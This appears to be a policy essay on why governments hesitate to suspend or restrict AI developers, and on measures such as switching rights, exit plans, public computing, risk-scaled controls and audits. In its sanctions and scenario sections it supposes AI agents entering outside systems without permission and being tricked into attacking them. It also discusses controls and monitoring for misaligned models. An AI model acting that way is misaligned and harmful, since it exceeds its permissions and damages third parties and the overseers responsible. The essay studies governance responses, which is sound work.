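Officials most often defend light regulation by pointing to China. Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies. The following month, OpenAI told the U.S. government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030."

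This argument would work even in a country where nobody used AI. Suppose a government's only promising developer had no customers, and a safety rule would delay its next model by six months. If officials believed a rival state would use those months to build a decisive weapon first, they might reject the rule even though no hospital, bank or army depended on the developer. Vance's phrase "just as it's taking off" describes an industry whose importance lies mostly in the future.

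Dependence protects developers best against a suspension of service, whereas fear of China should protect them best against limits on training and research. Fear of China should protect even a developer with few customers, but it should do little for a company far behind the frontier. If China accepted the same limits, this fear should protect developers less, but a hospital that had lost its software would be no better off. Trump's reluctance to slow AI after the test breaches of 2026 fits fear of China at least as well as it fits dependence. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that he has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage.

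Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and the speed gained makes the country safer. He disputes all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards makes a lasting sacrifice for a short-lived advantage. A supporter of the race could draw the opposite conclusion, that a narrow lead makes every month of delay more dangerous. The gap also depends on the test. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind its leading American rivals in the July 2026 hacking test.

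The administration has not put the race with China first in every decision. According to Lau and colleagues, it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Officials could reply that the sales keep Chinese developers reliant on American suppliers. But if the administration rejects safety rules for fear of helping China and still approves chip sales to Chinese companies, it may be responding to pressure from American industry as well as to competition with China.

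### Whether users take the developers' side

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that wide use can also protect companies such as Amazon and Uber by giving them political power, because consumers who value a cheap, convenient service resist rules that threaten it. In 2015, for example, New York's mayor shelved a plan to limit Uber's growth after the company added a feature to its app that warned customers of long waits. Companies can lose this support when people think of themselves as citizens instead of customers, as they may after a scandal. New York did cap the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018.

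If the argument applies to AI, heavy users should be less willing than others to restrict developers. Four American surveys from autumn 2026 are relevant to this prediction: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026); the AP-NORC poll, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group; and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

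| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow (AP-NORC) | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Navigator Research | Americans | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, October 7–15 | Whether government should do more, or companies should regulate themselves | Nearly 70% want government to do more |
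| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, September 16–18 | Whether to stop or slow AI, and who should manage it | Slow it without stopping it, with companies and government sharing responsibility |

Support for regulation crosses party lines. In Georgia, 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to do more. Public opinion on competing with China is less clear. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents rated competing with countries like China a highly important goal for the government, while CBS News found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The questions differ, and someone can want the United States to develop AI faster without putting that ahead of human control of AI, which about eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents rated highly important.

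The best available evidence on users goes against Culpepper and Thelen's hypothesis. Navigator Research found support for more regulation "even among AI's heaviest users and biggest fans." One of the Georgia voters, a Republican who uses ChatGPT so much that she jokingly calls it her boyfriend, wanted both the company and the government to be accountable.

But these questions are about regulation in general, which people can approve of without giving anything up. Uber's customers took the company's side when the city's plan threatened their rides. None of the four surveys appears to have included a question about whether people would accept losing an AI service they use. It would be better to ask half of the respondents about outside audits and the other half about a one-month suspension of the model they use most, and to record how often each person uses that model and whether they could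 do their job without it. If heavy users supported audits as much as everyone else but opposed the suspension much more strongly, Culpepper and Thelen would be right about suspension, the sanction that matters most.

Workers' views are harder still to interpret, because exposure to AI can mean relying on it or being at risk of replacement by it. In the CBS News survey, worry about jobs was strongest among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. That suggests people who feel threatened want more control, but the survey measured their fears, not how exposed their jobs are. More workers expected AI to make their work easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. An accountant who can no longer finish her work without an AI agent might oppose suspending it and still want strict rules on dismissals.

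### Why developers ask for rules

The heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, partly to let government regulation catch up. This seems to count against the claim that dependence protects developers, since a company that felt safe from regulation would seem to have no reason to invite it. But the rules they want may not threaten them, and there are at least three plausible motives for their call.

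The simplest explanation is that they mean it. Amodei has given his own money to the side that wants stricter rules, and Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit tied to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic also risked billions in revenue over the two uses it denied the Pentagon. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed more coordination on safety while its president was funding the network that wants lighter rules.

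Developers may instead want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it mainly serves their interests. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this theory of *regulatory capture* to AI. A few large companies gain a great deal from a favorable rule, while its costs are spread so thinly over the public that few people organize against it. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of a developer's $24 billion annual revenue, but half of a startup's $40 million.

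The bills under discussion don't fit that example well, because most startups would fall below their thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Utah's bill reserved its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Large developers could still use such rules against one another, since a company that already has elaborate safety procedures would pay less to comply than one that has to build them.

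A third possibility is that developers will accept oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits, as Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in RedState. His precedent is the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines, which Congress created after lawsuits threatened the vaccine supply. Manufacturers got substantial protection from liability because the country needed their product. Developers could ask for the same once hospitals and banks relied on their models, so this motive, unlike the other two, requires that institutions already depend on AI.

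Kendal concedes that there is "scant evidence" of such a plan. There are signs of bargaining over other things. Exame reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed cooperating with the government in return for regulatory relief, and in 2026 it lobbied for protection from antitrust law so that competitors could share information. Neither measure would shield OpenAI from a victim's lawsuit, and sharing information about dangerous behavior could make AI safer.

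These motives can coexist, and public statements won't distinguish them. Developers' reactions to the details of a bill reveal more. A sincerely worried developer should support a rule that costs it more than its rivals, and should keep supporting it after an incident of its own. A developer that wants to burden rivals should oppose exemptions for smaller companies. One that wants legal protection should lose interest if Congress removes the bill's liability protections.

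Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could provide a test of this kind. A company that backed the July version but opposes the new one may have wanted preemption more than audits. But the rewrite also expands incident reporting and adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, so a company could object to those additions instead. Lobbying filings will show which developers lobbied on the bill, but researchers would need the letters and draft amendments those developers sent to Congress to learn what they asked for.

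## Measures to reduce dependence and keep sanctions credible

The bills that developers lobbied over would mostly make them disclose more about their models, which would do little for a hospital that lost the model it uses. Which other measures could help depends on how many developers a sanction covers. If officials suspend one developer, its customers need another supplier. A contract with a second developer is useless when officials have to restrict every leading developer at once, so the sanction itself has to leave some service running.

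### Federal purchasing rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget already instructs US agencies to avoid relying on one AI supplier. Its 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* requires them to license AI in ways that avoid lock-in and asks them to look for signs of it when testing products. Contracts should also provide for knowledge transfer and for moving data and models, according to National Law Review. The memo covers contracts put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and older ones extended after that date.

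The memo exempts intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it doesn't cover the classified networks where Claude was hardest to replace. It also exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has since turned the policy into contract terms for large language models. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the new clause applies to GSA bids from October 19, 2026, and that officials may add it to existing contracts. Contractors must help agencies export their data in standard formats and move to another service, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). They must also give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If a developer plans to retire a model, the contractor has five business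 days to report this.

The clause also lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the June draft would have allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Using this right may still be expensive for an agency. If it ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor owes at most 25 percent of the order's value towards decommissioning costs. On a $4 million order with $3 million of such costs, the agency would have to pay at least $2 million itself.

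GSA issued the clause as a policy that it can withdraw, and the clause must still go through formal rulemaking. Nobody yet knows whether it helps agencies leave a contractor faster. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete the agency's data and fine-tuned weights unless told otherwise, so an agency that has not tested its exports on another model may discover too late that they are incomplete.

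Keeping a second supplier ready to take over costs money every year. Suppose a benefits agency would need 20 weeks to replace its model from scratch, but only three if it kept another model tested and gave it a tenth of the work. The backup costs $1.5 million a year, and each week without AI costs $5 million. If the chance of a suspension is 2 percent a year, the backup prevents an average of $1.7 million in losses a year and is worth buying. At 1 percent it prevents only $850,000, and the agency would sensibly decline it. But the backup also makes the government's threat to suspend the first developer more believable, which benefits people who never deal with the agency, so there is good reason to pay for backups from a central budget.

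Purchasing rules can also reduce the number of suppliers. According to JD Supra, new vendors of cloud-based AI need a federal security authorization before they can sell to agencies. Small companies face another difficulty because they build on models they don't control. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March 2026 draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every provision, even though its only contract with that provider was a standard online agreement.

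GSA narrowed the clause after complaints to cover only purchases in which the language model is a material feature (Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026)). Contractors are still responsible for models they don't control. GSA could reduce the burden on small firms by collecting assurances once from each large developer, instead of asking every reseller to obtain them.

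Making it easier for agencies to leave a supplier also makes it easier to drop one for a bad reason. GSA's clause lets the government check models for "unsolicited ideological content." FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worries that officials could use this to reject companies whose content they dislike. Congress could guard against this by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal. Keeping agencies locked in would also protect suppliers from political retaliation, but it would protect careless suppliers too.

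### A legal right to switch

Since September 12, 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar online services a right to leave. Contracts can require no more than two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, so a difficult exit could still last nine. Providers may charge only what the move costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they may not charge for it at all. Companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure must help a customer get comparable results from the new service. Other providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export the customer's data.

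The Data Act works better for stored files than for AI workflows. A customer of a covered AI service could take away its prompts and outputs, but the provider can withhold its own trade secrets, which may well include the weights of a fine-tuned model. Even a complete export wouldn't ensure that old prompts work as well on a new model. The Act's terms are also more generous for customers who leave a provider than for those who keep a second one as a backup, because providers can still charge the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two services side by side.

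*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) compares such rules with the right to keep a telephone number when changing carriers. The economist Brian Viard found that carriers began charging American businesses less after the businesses gained that right for toll-free numbers in 1993. This is evidence that portability improves a customer's bargaining position, although a telephone number is much easier to transfer than an agent workflow.

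Developers can object that common standards would lock a young technology into its present form, as typists' habits did with the keyboard layout. Regulators could avoid most of this problem by standardizing request formats, logs and exports, but not the models themselves. Compliance also costs small providers proportionally more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for some of small providers' existing contracts and for custom-built services.

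### Exit plans and critical suppliers to finance

Besides requiring exit plans from European banks, supervisors can oversee technology suppliers directly. They designate the providers that matter most to finance under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 17, 2025. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

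Supervisors can inspect a designated provider and make recommendations. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the provider's service. The order binds the banks, so it works even if no regulator has the power to switch off the developer's model.

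Under rules that took effect on January 1, 2025, British financial regulators can set standards for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical, and can restrict or prohibit those suppliers' services to financial firms. The Treasury had not designated any company by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee urged it to move faster.

Leaving a supplier can itself do serious harm. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system. The migration left up to 1.9 million of them unable to use online banking, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. TSB had chosen the date and prepared for years, while a bank whose AI developer is suspended might have only days to switch. Regular exit exercises would find some of the faults in advance, but they would disrupt normal work.

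The backup may also fail at the same time as the service it is meant to replace. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. A bank that had contracts with both developers could have lost access to both. Supervisors could require backups for essential work to use a different cloud and a different network provider. This would cost more, and it would not be needed for an order that suspends only one developer, because the shared cloud would keep running.

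### Military systems that can change models

A military can design an AI system from the start to keep working if it loses a supplier. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes treating each commercial model as a replaceable part. State-controlled software would choose which model handles a task, and the models would return their analysis in a common format. The software would then apply the military's own rules and pass the result to a person, who would decide whether to act.

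Wei and Shu would also let the military stay on a tested version of a model instead of accepting every update. When no approved model is available, the system would continue in a reduced mode. They propose testing, before purchase, whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. The Pentagon's removal of Claude suggests that the proposal would solve only part of the problem. Even with a common output format, the many prompts and workflows made with Claude Code in the Maven targeting system would have needed rewriting. To prepare for a switch, the military would also have needed to keep prompts for a second model and test both versions of each workflow, which could add considerably to the cost.

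The software that connects the models could become the new source of lock-in. If one contractor owns it, the Pentagon may be able to change models in a day but need years to change contractors. Wei and Shu argue that the state must control this software. The state would probably still hire a company to write it, so the contract would have to give the state the code and the right to let others modify it.

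A developer also has less power to refuse harmful uses when its models are replaceable, because the customer can take the work to a rival, as the Pentagon did. GSA's March draft would have gone further by prohibiting models from refusing government requests on the basis of the supplier's policies.

Losing this safeguard is a real drawback, but it was fragile because it lasted only as long as the developer had no competition and its managers didn't change their minds. A law against the same use would bind every supplier and the military itself. Until Congress passes one, making models replaceable gives more of the decision to the officials who want to use them.

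### Public computing capacity

Governments could also run models on their own computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Swiss public institutions used another public machine, Alps, to train Apertus, a fully open model that they released in September 2025. These projects show that the public sector can build and train useful systems. They don't show that it can match the leading developers or take over a hospital network's work at short notice.

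In an emergency, running models matters more than training them. A government could keep an approved open-weight model on a public machine and reserve enough capacity for hospitals, benefit payments and other essential services. To keep the chips from sitting idle, researchers could use them in normal times and give them up in an emergency. Officials would have to rehearse the changeover.

Public machines rely on the same few chip suppliers as private ones. But installed chips keep working if their maker stops selling, so these machines are a useful reserve for months or years. American rules may make it harder to choose a model for them. According to FedScoop, GSA's clause doesn't require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but it has no such exemption for models released with only their weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

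A few large public data centers would give governments an alternative to the private clouds and still be easy to monitor. Spreading chips among many owners also reduces dependence on the large clouds, but Barnett warns that it makes a later limit on training harder to enforce. Barnett would keep chip production concentrated and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could use chips remotely instead.

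### Deciding on sanctions before an incident

Officials under pressure to keep a service running may find it easier to apply a rule than to make a new decision. A law could require a developer whose agents enter an outside system without permission to disable the agents' internet access until independent testers approve a fix. The developer would know the penalty beforehand, and its customers could prepare for losing that function.

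Such rules can take effect too late, as American bank supervision shows. Since 1992 regulators have had to take set steps as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank within 90 days if its capital drops to 2 percent of its assets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2011 that failed banks had still caused large losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. An AI rule triggered only by serious harm would have the same weakness, so the triggers should also include failed safety tests and minor breaches.

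Fixed penalties can be too harsh for trivial incidents, and they give developers a reason to hide incidents. A law could lower the penalty when a developer reports an incident promptly, and let officials waive it if they publish their reasons. Waivers would restore some of the discretion that fixed penalties were meant to limit, but each one would leave a public record.

Permits that expire would also change what happens when officials do nothing. Japan's reactors stayed off after Fukushima partly because they had to stop for regular inspections and needed permission to restart. If developers had to renew permission for their newest models every six months, an official who was afraid to order a suspension could withhold renewal instead. But customers would face constant uncertainty and might have to plan twice a year for the possible loss of a model.

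Partial suspensions limit the damage by leaving older or less risky models in use. After the June 2026 export order, most of Fable 5's users could return to Claude Opus 4.8 because Anthropic still offered it. Developers retire models to free computing power and staff, so a rule could require them to keep the previous generation ready for a year. Storage would cost almost nothing, since the weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. Testing an old model, fixing its security flaws and keeping customers' software compatible with it would cost much more.

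The older model may have the same flaw, so outside testers should examine both generations before an emergency. Regulators also need to check that a developer running old models isn't secretly training new ones on the same chips. Barnett calls for monitoring devices that can distinguish running a model from training one, but notes that they have to get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by governments.

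### Shutdown plans and systemically important developers

Mehta proposes that AI developers write plans for interrupting or retiring dangerous models, similar to banks' living wills, partly because writing them would reveal hidden dependencies. A plan could list the customers who have no substitute for the service, identify functions that engineers can switch off separately, and name a company that could run the service if the developer collapsed. Mehta notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained commitments to pause, which a 2026 rewrite replaced with roadmaps and risk reports.

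A living will can also fail when it is needed. Credit Suisse had one when it neared collapse in March 2023, but instead of following it, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by the bank's rival UBS and backed it with public guarantees. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. A shutdown plan for an AI developer would be more credible if regulators had practiced it with real customers and if it offered several smaller steps before a full closure. Giving another company a stored copy of the model would make it easier to keep services running but would create another target for thieves.

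Governments would probably impose such plans only on the largest developers. Mehta suggests a category for AI companies whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the whole industry, based on their models' capabilities, their share of computing power and how many other systems rely on them. The closest existing rule is in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes a model poses that risk if its training used enough computing power, and does not directly consider how hard the model would be to replace.

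Designation could backfire if investors read it as a promise of rescue, because they might lend to the company at lower rates and the company might take more risks. But American experience after 2008 suggests that companies don't always want to be designated. The insurer MetLife sued to have its designation removed and won in 2016, and General Electric sold much of its finance business before regulators lifted its designation the same year. The extra rules apparently cost these companies more than any implied guarantee was worth. An AI developer might judge differently, particularly if designation also helped it win government contracts. The law could state that public support is for customers and that shareholders must take losses first, but Credit Suisse's shareholders still received about 3 billion Swiss francs when the bank was rescued.

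### Mehta's safety buffers

Banks that take greater risks have to hold more capital. Mehta would apply the same principle to AI models that developers use internally, and require stronger controls as a model's potential for harm grows. The proposal has three measurements. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. *A* measures the model's autonomy compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* measures its reach compared with the most widely deployed model. If *C* is 100 units, *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5, the score is 40. If the developer removed tools that let the model act on its own and *A* fell to 0.4, the score would fall to 20.

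The second measurement counts hours of adversarial testing, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access. If a developer's own staff test a model for 2,000 hours with full access, but each hour counts as only 0.3 because they aren't independent, they contribute 600 weighted hours. Fully independent outsiders who test it for 500 hours through the ordinary customer connection would contribute 100 on Mehta's provisional weights, or 500 with full access. The third measurement, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long tasks.

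A model would face stronger controls if it had a high risk score, had undergone little testing or behaved unreliably. These controls include isolating the model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment and requiring outside audits. Controls would also tighten when the industry advances quickly and relax when progress slows. A public index would track the pace of progress, and officials would have to explain their response to it. If a model crossed a danger threshold agreed beforehand, controls could tighten at once.

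These would be partial sanctions that developers could anticipate. A model with wider reach would face stricter controls, whereas dependence might otherwise make regulators more lenient. But *R* is a relative score, so if every developer's models doubled their reach, each *R* would stay the same even though the economy might depend on the industry far more. Regulators can therefore use the formula to identify a model that has become unusually important, but they would need to add an absolute measure to detect a general rise in dependence.

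Nobody has tried the system yet. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive reports and the government's AI testing center, CAISI, would evaluate models. Neither body can currently compel a developer to report. Exercises would then test how quickly officials respond to a simulated theft or dangerous jump in capability.

Developers would have an incentive to manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their risk estimates. Under current international standards, a bank's own estimate cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. With the same limit, a developer whose standard score was 40 could not report less than 29. Mehta suggests publishing both scores so outsiders can see the gap.

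Mehta also warns that a hostile government could use the system to punish companies it dislikes, and proposes court review, limits on how officials may use the data, and an expiry date that only legislators can extend. Critics could object that uncertain numbers would make weak oversight look rigorous. Mehta responds by treating the scores as measurements to test and correct. That is reasonable for a pilot, but such scores would be a poor basis for large fines.

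### Outside audits and liability

An audit can make a sanction narrower and shorter. If inspectors find that only a model's agents are dangerous, officials can leave its chat service running. They can also end a suspension sooner, because they don't have to rely on the developer's word that it has fixed the problem. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a strong enough independent audit prevents harm even when customers are locked in.

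American states have begun to require outside checks. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law will soon make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors, while California will soon start designating and overseeing the organizations that verify AI risks. They also report that a leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with lawmakers, would have overridden state rules on evaluation and let developers pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

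An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may be reluctant to lose them. A government could instead charge all large developers a levy and choose the auditors itself. Confidential access would take up developers' staff time and increase the risk of leaks, so small companies with less dangerous models should face lighter checks.

Some technology executives prefer an industry-run body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version without such laws or supervision would be in a weak position to suspend its own members.

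Liability makes a developer pay for harm while leaving its service running. It can also work when regulators struggle to gather evidence of the developer's conduct, if victims only have to prove that the product was defective and caused their loss. New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under these rules, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a company such as Hugging Face could not recover its own business losses.

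A major disaster could cost more than a developer owns. Compulsory insurance would cover part of the difference, and insurers would have reason to inspect the developers they insure. In the American nuclear industry, if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance, the other operators must contribute up to a fixed limit. A similar pool for AI developers could compensate more victims and would encourage developers to watch one another, but it would also spread one company's losses to its rivals at a bad time. A limit on each year's payments would reduce that danger. Courts could also put a bankrupt developer under new owners, so that customers keep the service and shareholders bear the loss.

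### Separating cloud companies from AI developers

Some sanctions could do more damage through financial markets than through lost service. Two antitrust measures would reduce the links that spread financial losses, though their supporters propose them mostly to increase competition.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest barring cloud companies from also building AI models. Their precedent is a 1906 law that stopped American railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favor their own products. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce, because regulators only need to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. Requiring cloud companies to treat all developers equally is less drastic but takes constant monitoring. Equal access could still help after a developer is suspended, since its rivals would need to rent computing power quickly to serve its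 customers.

A ban on common ownership would mainly affect Google, which owns both a large cloud and a leading developer. Amazon and Microsoft mostly hold stakes in developers, and Sharma argues that antitrust agencies should make companies unwind such stakes. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion after OpenAI's restructuring. If a ban on training halved OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose about $67.5 billion on paper. Without the stake, Microsoft would avoid that loss, but OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services would still give it a financial interest in OpenAI. Regulators would therefore also need to limit guarantees and large purchase commitments, or at least require companies to disclose them.

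In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a detailed study of these partnerships, and the commission is reportedly examining Microsoft's AI and cloud business. Waiting to act risks letting the market tip. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, based on the history of the large technology platforms, that fines and cases lasting years do not restore competition once that has happened.

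Separation could also weaken developers. Cloud companies have paid for much of the developers' computing, and a developer without a rich shareholder might collapse under a sanction that it could survive today. Forced sales during a market fall could start the slump regulators wanted to avoid. Regulators could reduce both risks by banning new cross-shareholdings first and giving companies several years to sell existing ones. Even then, separation would protect lenders and shareholders more than users, because a hospital that has lost access to a model doesn't regain it when the developer changes owners.

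### One unsafe model or a whole generation

Suppose a government discovers that agents built on one developer's newest model can be tricked into attacking outside systems. Suspending the model for eight weeks would avoid $8 billion of expected harm. If its customers had no substitute, they would lose $3 billion a week, or $24 billion in total, so officials would probably hesitate.

If the developer had kept its previous model ready, and that model could do 60 percent of the work immediately, the total loss would fall to $9.6 billion, which is still more than the harm avoided. If customers had also tested rival models and could move another 25 percent of the work to them after two weeks, the loss would fall to $5.1 billion, and the suspension would be worthwhile. Multi-supplier contracts, export rights and exit exercises make the move to rival models possible.

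Suppose testers find the same flaw in the newest models of all the leading developers. Suspending those models for eight weeks would avoid $30 billion of harm, but users could not switch to a rival's newest model. Without any substitutes, they would lose $10 billion a week, or $80 billion in total. If older models could do 60 percent of the work, the loss would fall to $32 billion, still slightly more than the harm avoided. Computing power should not be the main obstacle to running the older models, because the suspension would free the chips used by the newest ones. If organizations had also kept enough trained staff and public computing to restore another 10 percent of the work, the loss would fall to $24 billion, and officials could justify the suspension.

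| Measure | One developer's newest model is unsafe | All leading developers' newest models are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, portability, exit exercises | Large help | Little help, except in moving to older or open models |
| Previous models kept ready | Large help | Main source of continued service |
| Public computing and trained staff | Some help | Keep essential services going |
| Penalties fixed in advance | Make the threat credible | Same, and no suspended developer loses customers to another |
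| Outside audits | Show which functions to suspend | Show whether older models share the flaw |
| Separate ownership of clouds and developers | Limits losses at companies that fund the developer | Limits the spread of losses, but all developers still lose value |

If the older models also had the flaw, staff and public computing would restore only 10 percent of the work, and a full suspension would cost $72 billion. Officials would do better to switch off only the agents and keep the chat services running, provided they had required developers to build the agents so that they could be switched off separately.
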